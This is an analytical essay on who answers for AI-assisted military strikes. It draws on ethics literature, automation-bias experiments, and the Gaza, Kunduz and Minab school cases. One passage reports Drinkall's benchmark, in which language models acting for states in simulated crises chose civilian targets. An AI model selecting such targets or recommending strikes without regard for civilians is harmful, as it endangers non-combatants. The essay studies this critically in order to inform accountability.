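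Deterrence also works only on people who could have acted differently. Court-martialling the analyst would not give the next analyst more than two minutes per file, though it might teach her to write files that protect herself. Threatening to punish whoever set the two-minute limit could get the limit changed. The rule against scapegoating is therefore needed both for fairness to the analyst and because punishing people who have no power does little to protect the next clinic.

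Simpson and Müller grant in a footnote that the law might prevent many deaths by making someone liable for every wrongful killing by a robot, whether or not anyone was to blame. Such liability looks like responsibility without power, but that depends largely on who bears it. A manufacturer or a ministry can at least improve the robot, whereas the soldier beside it usually can't.

An army will learn why its software listed a clinic as a target only if someone is required to find out. But the people who know most about an error are often the ones who made it, and they have good reason to keep quiet if they expect to go to prison for it. An army that wants to learn may therefore have to promise lenience for honest mistakes, even if that weakens deterrence somewhat.

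### The restraint that comes from deciding

In 1963 Pope John XXIII wrote that it was hard to believe anyone would dare to take responsibility for starting a nuclear war, but that one might start by chance. Leo XIV (2025) quotes the passage in *Towards an “unarmed and disarming” peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026. The remark assumes that people are less willing to make such a decision if they have to take responsibility for it. If so, the danger is greatest when nobody has to.

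Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies much the same idea to military AI. He regards guilt and hesitation as signs that commanders take their responsibility seriously, and thinks they keep killing from becoming routine. He borrows Walzer's idea of *dirty hands*, that a leader may be right to use violence to prevent something worse but remains responsible for the harm he does. The Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, published the chapter, but Filler speaks only for himself.

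Filler worries that commanders may treat AI outputs as "moral insulation". By the time a proposed strike reaches them, software has scored the target and estimated the damage, and staff have run their checks. Approving it can then feel like confirming a technical result. He calls this a "moral car wash", and fears that commanders will believe that the system certified the risk and that they never really chose to kill anyone. He sees a similar danger when software predicts an enemy attack. Leaders who know only that an attack is possible might wait, but a single high probability estimate can make striking first look like routine risk management.

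These are psychological claims, and Filler argues for them more than he demonstrates them. His own remarks on drones also complicate them. He reports that drone crews who watch people for long periods through high-definition cameras often feel close to them and suffer for it afterwards, so distance alone does not spare people the burden of killing. Perhaps it matters more whether the person deciding ever sees the people who will die, and the commander at the headquarters saw only a file about a building.

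Having to decide personally does not always restrain someone from killing, either. Soldiers have massacred people face to face, out of fear or revenge, knowing exactly whom they were killing. The argument from restraint probably supports giving the decision to someone who has the time and evidence to take it seriously, but it gives little support to merely writing an officer's name on an approval form, because the officer may feel no more responsible than before.

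### Delegating authority

Under the armed forces' own version of the rule against impunity, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. Filler opens his chapter with a remark to this effect from Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony to a US congressional committee. He also cites US Navy Regulations, under which a captain is responsible for her ship even when she is not on the bridge. If the ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep, the navy may relieve her of command.

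The captain had power over the watch, even though she controlled nothing while asleep. She had trained the watch and written its orders, and she could have told the crew when to wake her. Filler says that navies do not punish leaders for every failure, but remove those who have not built a crew that can be trusted without constant supervision. Losing a command is also much less severe than a conviction, and an officer accepts that risk when she takes the post.

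Simpson and Müller defend something similar by turning Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller hold that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that giving a weapon to a person or machine that is not competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to hand a learner driver the car keys and let her drive off alone.

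The philosopher Hans Jonas offered a more general reason in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). His model was a parent, who is responsible for a child because the child's life is in the parent's power, not because the parent has done anything wrong. Jonas argued that as technology extends what people can do, their responsibility grows with it, and so does their duty to find out what their actions will cause. If software allows a commander to approve a hundred strikes a day instead of five, he must answer for twenty times as many strikes but has no more time to check them. On Jonas's view, he should not approve more strikes than he can know enough about.

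Filler reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks commanders have more to understand as systems become more capable, and that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. He therefore denies that AI by itself creates a responsibility gap. Any gap, he writes, is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". If nobody understands a system well enough to foresee its effects, the people who authorised its use have already done wrong by using it.

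This covers most of what might have gone wrong at the headquarters, but not a death that nobody could have foreseen. Filler would say the commander must bear that death too, even if he is not to blame.

Filler's maxim, "responsibility follows authority", is also fair only if the army accurately describes who has authority. Suppose the defence ministry orders the commander to use the software, sets him a daily number of strikes and keeps the test results to itself. He formally authorises every strike, but he can find out whether the system is reliable only by disobeying. If he alone had to answer for the clinic, he would be a scapegoat, just one of higher rank than the analyst. Filler gives developers, operators, commanders and states each a share of responsibility "where authority resides", so his maxim, applied consistently, would hold the ministry responsible too.

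Leo XIV also criticises political and military leaders, on grounds that readers can accept without sharing his religion. In the peace message he accuses them of a growing tendency to "shirk responsibility" as decisions about life and death are increasingly "delegated" to machines. The quotation marks around "delegated" are his. Filler, following the political theorist Toni Erskine, likewise says that commanders who treat an algorithm's output as authoritative are abdicating rather than delegating. Leo calls delegating such decisions to machines a betrayal of the principles of humanism on which every civilisation rests, and blames concentrated private financial interests for pushing states towards it. He also quotes Benedict XVI's warning against speaking as if events came from "anonymous impersonal forces".

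In May 2026 he addressed AI again at the highest level of papal teaching, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers.

### If the machine would kill fewer people

Insisting on an answerable human may lead to more deaths. According to Simpson and Müller, the roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that armies may use killer robots so long as fewer people die as a result, and he expects that fewer would. Robots do not panic, tire or take revenge. If keeping someone answerable means sending a soldier where a robot would have made fewer mistakes, some civilians die because of that requirement.

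Arguments that count lives in this way have a familiar weakness, which is that they can justify sacrificing a few people to save many. Simpson and Müller therefore try to reach Arkin's conclusion by another route. They ask whether each person who faces the risk could reasonably accept it. To show the difference, they imagine policies for a population of 20 million, the first two of which they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman:

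| Policy | Who faces what risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; 1 million people: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; 10 million people: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk to make everyone else safer. Those people could reasonably object. Nobody could make this complaint about G, because it leaves everyone safer than before. H spreads the remaining risk more fairly, but Simpson and Müller think it is not available in war. An army that sends robots removes its own soldiers from danger but leaves the enemy's civilians in it. The choice is between G and the current risks of war, and they think the civilians should prefer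 G.

Simpson and Müller argue that even patients in a clinic can gain from a machine that attacks targets for the enemy. They compare it to a dam that a council builds above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. In the same way, the patients gain if an army with robots is less likely to kill them wrongly than an army made up only of people. The robots must meet that condition and also be as safe for civilians as technology allows.

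Some wrongful deaths will remain, and there may be nobody to blame for them, as with Simpson and Müller's collapsing bridge. Someone may still owe compensation, just as a drug company may owe it for a rare side effect of a drug it was right to sell.

Whether robots would be safer is far from settled. Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question, and cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who argues that they would not be. The easiest cases are places with few civilians, such as the air or the deep sea, and a clinic in a city is much harder. The comparison also depends on how often an army attacks. If software cuts the share of wrong targets from 10% to 5%, but allows the army to strike 300 buildings instead of 100, the army wrongly destroys 15 buildings instead of 10. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the related worry that such weapons may make governments too ready to go to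 war.

Nobody will know whether robots are safer unless someone has to investigate their strikes and report the results. Simpson and Müller largely agree. They would regulate killer robots rather than ban them. They want public authorities to test, inspect and license the robots, and would blame the authorities if they failed to do so.

A person can also answer for an attack without having approved it. An army can let a gun fire automatically and still require the officer who switched it on to explain why he did so there and then. This requirement need not cause any more deaths. The objection applies fully only to a rule that a person must approve every attack, and only where that person makes the results worse. If human approval leads to six wrongful deaths where the machine alone would cause four, anyone who still insists on approval has to accept two more deaths.

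Filler comes close to conceding this. He writes that a commander who turns down a more discriminating system in favour of a familiar human process does not stay innocent, because the commander accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". Elsewhere he objects that a machine can be consistent without being moral, and that it cannot recognise mercy. This is true, but it seems a poor reason to accept the deaths of the two people who could have lived.

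The main disagreement is over what someone has to answer for. Sparrow wants someone to answer for each death, allowing for the occasional accident, while Simpson and Müller want people to answer for the *rate* of wrongful deaths. As an illustration, they mention robots that attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. Under their scheme, an official could truthfully tell the families that the strike on the clinic was within the permitted rate, but that would give them little of an answer.

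A more serious problem is who sets the rate at which robots may kill civilians by mistake. The council that builds the dam answers to the villagers, who can vote it out if they think the dam unsafe. The regulator who sets the rate for robots works for the government whose soldiers they protect, and would never have to answer to the civilians across the front, despite having power over their lives. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly ordered societies to the laws of war, but this leaves out the patients of a clinic bombed by a well-ordered one.

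## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

An army that mistakenly bombs a clinic on the advice of software can point out that an officer approved the strike. The software only ranked the clinic as a target, and the officer could have refused to bomb it, so formally the decision was his.

The public seems to want a person in that position. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of six military uses of AI in every country. They add that the person has to understand what the system is doing and be able to step in when it goes wrong. The commander had the authority to step in, but it is unclear whether he had much chance of using it on the right file.

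### From the ranking to the signature

Suppose the city has 10,000 buildings. The software ranks them all, and the analyst opens only the files at the top, so most buildings drop out of consideration without a person ever looking at them. The files also leave out information. The clinic's file shows the suspicious phones but no ambulance movements, because nobody gave the software that data. And because the file is meant to explain why the clinic ranks fourth, it will mostly contain reasons to bomb it.

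The file also includes a score, say 0.94. This might mean that 94 out of 100 buildings with that score turned out to be military, which would be useful to know, or it might only rank this building above the next one. Either way, instead of working out what the building is, the commander looks for a reason to disagree with the score, and usually he has none. A language model can add a page of confident prose to the score. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, warns that such fluency may lead officers to believe that the model is reasoning and distract them from how often these models produce false statements.

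Software that finds targets faster than people can investigate them also creates time pressure, even on a quiet day. Buildings do not move, so a planned strike on one does not require a decision in 90 seconds, but reviewers hurry because many other targets are waiting.

A commander with doubts also needs a way to pursue them. If an analyst had picked the clinic herself, he could ask her why and notice if she hesitated. But if she can only tell him that the software ranked it, he can't question the choice any further. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (Khyati Singh, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes almost the same hypothetical case, in which software mistakes a hospital for a command centre and the analyst who relays the target cannot see the data behind it.

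Finally, refusing is harder than approving, because approval takes only a signature while a refusal needs a reason and perhaps an awkward call to a superior. If the commander refuses and the building turns out to have been directing rocket fire, he has overruled both a score of 0.94 and his own staff, whereas if he approves and it turns out to be a clinic, he can put some of the blame on both. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research that points the other way, in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. That ought to favour an officer who holds fire, but in a headquarters that approves nearly everything, people notice a refusal more than an approval.

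### What people do with a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. People might bomb a clinic because the software listed it (an error of commission) or overlook a command post because the software left it out (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

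Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice that the experimenters attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

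Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate was 20% among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

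The switching rates alone can't support all of that. Changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, and the best-informed group changed its answers even less often than the group that supposedly distrusted AI. Horowitz and Kahn have some better evidence. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to listen to advice.

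*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference. Participants saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot, whose opinions were random, introduced itself as fallible.

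When the robot disagreed, 135 participants in a university laboratory reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Among 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's human manner explains little of this, because people still reversed 65.1% of the time when its verdicts appeared in a plain text box. When the robot agreed with them, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information.

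These participants had no evidence left to check, only their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. Those who deferred to the robot had been less sure to begin with. Deferring in that position is not foolish, but an army should worry that they deferred so readily without any evidence that the robot was good at the task.

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Across all trials in these rounds, including those with correct advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates from the paper's statistical model were 8.3% for cadets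 and 18.2% for civilians, much lower than in Holbrook's experiments. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but being able to check the features probably helped participants reject wrong advice.

The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Their training may explain it, but they also took the test three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

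Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a bigger problem than bias. This figure looks doubtful. They describe these as trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but they count 516 for the cadets, which is about the number of *all* easier rounds with an algorithm's advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is about 524). If the count includes all those rounds, some of the "rejections" were cadets keeping a correct answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

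Kahn and colleagues also found that the cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. They take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life it might be, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. Whoever describes the software's test results to a commander therefore has some influence over what the commander approves.

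### Advice about values

Advice can also change how people weigh one life against another. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets took a three-month course in a simulated command post, 41 with a talking robot as their adviser and 21 with a person. Afterwards, they were given a fictional war in which saving soldiers would kill civilians. They had five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million).

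Each cadet made a choice, and then the familiar adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. After the first recommendation, 49% of the cadets advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human changed their choice, although several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

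The experiment had no group that answered the question again without advice, so some of the change in answers may come from being asked twice. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer, which suggests that many were returning to what they had believed all along. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the nearly equal rates are weak evidence that robots and people persuade equally well. Still, the advice contained no new facts, and very few cadets said they were just following it. Most gave moral reasons of their own, so a commander influenced by software in this way could sincerely say that the decision was his.

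### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

In all four experiments, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice. The commander at the headquarters sees the score first and may never form a view of his own to weigh against it. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, so the experiments provide no evidence about the buildings he never sees.

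Good software may cause more automation bias than bad software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft tests and Holbrook's experiments, the advice was no better than chance, so they did not reproduce the position of an officer who receives a twentieth file after the software has been right 19 times in a row.

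Other differences might make real officers more careful. They have colleagues, legal advisers and experience, and they know that people will die. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to the military's own procedures. Cadets are closer to real officers than online volunteers are, but most have never served in a headquarters, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. No participant in any of these studies had to refuse a target that a superior wanted. The experiments make it plausible that a person will approve a machine's mistake, but nobody can infer from them how often this will happen in a particular headquarters.

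### Two hundred files a day

Suppose the headquarters' software recommends 200 buildings a day and 95% of its recommendations are correct, which leaves 10 wrong ones a day. Reviewing all 200 files takes 5 hours at 90 seconds each, or about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The longer review would take eight to nine people an eight-hour shift.

The headquarters chooses 90 seconds. If reviewers catch 3 of the 10 errors and reject no genuine targets, they approve 197 buildings, 7 of them wrong. Review would then lower the share of wrong buildings from 5% to 3.6%. That is some improvement, but probably less than the families of the dead would assume if they heard that an officer had approved every strike.

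The result depends on three numbers, all of them invented:

| Recommendations a day | Share correct | Wrong | Errors caught | Wrong buildings approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 400 | 97.5% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Better software can help as much as better reviewers (third row), but a longer list can cancel out the gain (fourth row).

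The "95%" also has to mean the share of *recommendations* that are correct. A supplier might use the same figure for the share of all buildings that the software classifies correctly, in which case far fewer of its recommendations would be correct. If 50 of the city's 10,000 buildings are command posts, such software would list about 48 of them, along with nearly 500 buildings that are not command posts.

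More time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch more errors, either. Twenty minutes helps if they have photographs to look at, but hardly at all if the file contains only the phone records that led to the software's error. The errors may also share a cause, so a reviewer might catch every clinic on the list or none, depending on whether they know that patients carry phones. Reviewers could even pick up the software's errors by working with it. In the non-military experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they no longer had its help.

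Nobody can say in general whether 95% is realistic, but Drinkall's benchmark gives some idea of what can go wrong when language models propose the targets. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for the countries involved and picked actions over many turns. All three models selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. As a crisis went on, the average number of civilian deaths that the simulation assigned to the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

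Drinkall tested general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. The models had not been adapted for military use, and no person reviewed their choices. His figures therefore describe what a reviewer might receive, not what would happen afterwards. Still, switching from LLaMA 3.1 to Gemini 2.5 cut civilian strikes by about three quarters, whereas the hypothetical reviewers removed 3 errors in 10, so the official who chooses the software may well do more to protect the clinic than the officer who signs its file.

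An inquiry, however, will find the signature first. The officer who signs 200 files then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. He takes the blame and so protects the software's makers and the superiors who set the pace, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Singh does not use the term but likewise describes operators as "legally responsible for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent".

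Talk of automation bias can make this worse, because it places the fault in the officer's thinking. An officer ordered to clear 200 files in five hours may miss 7 errors without being biased. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions made higher up. But an officer who has 20 minutes and a folder of photographs, and never opens the folder, is responsible for what he would have seen there.

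### What the software can add

Even without software, the commander would have relied on files about the clinic that other people had put together, often in a hurry and sometimes from worse information. Singh grants that software can combine intelligence from many sources faster than any staff, and may help to estimate civilian harm more precisely. It could have shown ambulance movements alongside the phone records if someone had supplied the ambulance data. It can also log what each person saw and how long the file stayed open. People remember such details badly after a disaster, and have reasons to remember them in their own favor. With a log, the families could at least learn that the commander spent 90 seconds on the clinic's file.

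Machines also catch human errors, if people accept the correction. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the reverse in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot missile's tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, and the crews had worked under an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

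Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have been the wrong advice for the Patriot crews. It may be better to let trust depend on what the machine recommends. An officer who wrongly believes a warning that a building is a clinic can usually attack it later if better evidence turns up, but one who wrongly believes a recommendation to bomb can't undo the attack. Holbrook's participants leaned this way without being told to, as they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Being able to attack later doesn't help when the enemy is about to launch a rocket from the supposed clinic, but few of the 200 buildings on a planned list will be that urgent.

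### When approval is a decision

Singh proposes three tests. The operator must be able to explain why the software recommends this target and what it cannot tell apart, such as a fighter with a rifle and a civilian with a shovel. The operator must have enough time for a real legal assessment, and must be free to dismiss any recommendation, however high its score.

The commander plainly fails the test about time. He might pass the first test, at least in part, because he could point to the phones that led the software to rank the building. But the building was still a clinic. Understanding the recommendation is not enough if everything he knows about the target comes from the same data. Before he signs, he also needs evidence that could contradict the recommendation, such as a photograph or a hospital register.

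A commander must also be able to refuse in practice, not just formally. If he has never rejected a file, or must justify every rejection to a superior who counts strikes, an inquiry can infer very little from his right to refuse. He would need what Drinkall calls "meaningful human deliberation", which requires time, an awareness of the system's limits and the ability to compare the options critically.

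Whether the commander decided depends on what he would have done with a file containing an error he could have discovered. If he would probably have noticed the error and refused, then he did decide when he approved the clinic as a target, even if he got it wrong. If he would have signed regardless, he didn't decide, whatever authority he held. A headquarters could test this by adding a few files with known errors to the ones he reviews, without telling him.

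A commander who approves a recommendation without checking it has still decided to trust the software that day, and the families of those killed can ask him why he thought that was safe. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he could have worked differently. At 20 minutes a file, one officer can review 24 buildings in an eight-hour shift. If his superiors insist on 200, most of the choice about what to bomb has passed to them and to the people who set up the software's target ranking.

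## Who has answered for AI-assisted strikes in recent wars?

Armed forces killed civilians by mistake long before software ranked targets, and they seldom punished anyone severely for it. Three American cases show what happened after people made such errors without modern AI.

The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but a navy inquiry found that crew members under stress had misread and misreported the data. The system had not identified the plane as an airliner, so Kahn and colleagues are wrong to say that the crew rejected such an identification. The inquiry recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defence secretary decided not to discipline anyone, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States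 agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired repeatedly on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. In April 2016 the military published a redacted report and disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures included reprimands and removal from command, but no criminal charges.

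On 29 August 2021, a drone crew followed an aid worker's car in Kabul for hours, believing he was carrying a bomb. The missile strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Defense Department took responsibility in less than a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. An air force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach of the law of war, and no one was disciplined as a result.

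None of the three cases ended in a prosecution, and only Kunduz led to any punishment. The military was investigating itself, and the families had good reason to want more, but each time it explained publicly within seven months what it thought had gone wrong.

### Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. He reports that one system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to bomb, and another, Lavender, scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

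Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system, the Gospel, produced 100 in a day.

Abraham's April 2024 report on Lavender relies on six anonymous intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military approved the list for general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the military allowed a strike on a low-ranking militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and often bombed the men in their homes.

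At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those people it attacked, or on what other evidence, so this figure is not a death toll.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. It gave no review times or error rates of its own. Directives are weak evidence of what officers actually did. Six officers' accounts cannot establish how the whole army acted, though the officers were describing their own conduct and had little to gain by making it sound worse. The 20-second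 reviews and 10% error rate therefore remain allegations, but they are fairly specific and come from people who were there.

If the allegations are true, the reviewing officer should probably not bear most of the blame, for the same reason as the officer with 200 files a day. Other people made decisions with far larger effects. They accepted an error rate of one in ten and set the number of civilians that a strike on a junior fighter was allowed to kill. They also chose the score above which a name went on the list, and could have halved the list by raising it. They made these choices in advance, with time to think, and knew roughly what would follow, but the public doesn't know who they were.

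The Israeli military acted quickly in one case where the error was easier to trace. In April 2024 its drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, a food charity, after an officer mistook a bag for a gun. Within four days the military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more senior ones. Such discipline was exceptional. Action on Armed Violence, a London research group, counted 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the military said it was investigating or would investigate alleged wrongdoing by its forces. The group found that 88% had closed without a finding of fault or remained unresolved.

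### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had begun phoning parents to collect their children after news came that Tehran was being bombed, and some parents were at the gate when the missiles hit.

Nobody has a final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported about 150 the next day and later 168, and some reports citing them gave at least 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents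 and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 in all. The blast left many bodies unrecognisable, which may explain some of the difference.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps runs. Satellite images described in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. By 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that archived copies show the school also had a website.

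American forces nevertheless had the building on a target list. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of why, citing unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They describe small failures that added up, beginning with an outdated database entry that classified the site as a Guard facility.

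The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains that database, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that, for the school's entry, this was probably either the agency itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war. An inquiry into the strike would ideally start with the person responsible for updating the entry, but it is not publicly clear which organisation that person worked for.

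According to the Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that an analyst had detected changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An official went further, telling the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference affects how much the military can be said to have known. A note about a new wall should have led someone to check the site again, while a note that the building was a school should have led them to remove it from the target list. In either case, the people who developed the target apparently never saw the note.

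The stale entry may not be the only error behind the strike. One of the Post's sources said that the list described the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, United Nations investigators wrote that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The first two accounts could be versions of the same outdated description. The third would be a different mistake, about where the commander was that morning, and checking the satellite images would not have been enough to catch it.

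### What Maven did, and what people thought it did

American planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven and combines more than 150 sources of data. The Post reported that in the weeks before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also contained Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's military use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents. None of these reports establishes whether Claude processed any material on the school or, if it did, what it did with it.

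Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts. The target had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades, and the reviewers who checked it in the two days before the strike had no reason to doubt it unless they compared new images with old ones. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. If a reviewer had noticed something odd, image-analysis software could have compared the pictures pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that.

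Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times six months later agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but added that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven. They said people had entered the site into the system under its old classification, and the system had recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not say why.

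These accounts can both be right if people made the original mistake and the software then quickly passed it on to other people who thought the software would have caught it. This would be an error of omission, which the cadet experiments could not measure. It is also hard to prove in any one case. A reviewer who assumed the old entry was correct would have approved the target with or without Maven, and outsiders do not know what this target's reviewers believed.

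Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. If so, some in the military may have thought that Maven was checking the data when the contract left that to the military. Palantir and those users could then each have honestly believed that someone else was responsible for the check.

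After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to one person, it has already caught some. This makes it harder to argue that nobody could have built such a check before the war. But it doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to build one, and a customer who never asked for the function has weak grounds to complain that it was missing.

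The people who set the pace are easier to identify. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The officials describe a compressed schedule for finalising the targets, although the time saved could have gone into checking them.

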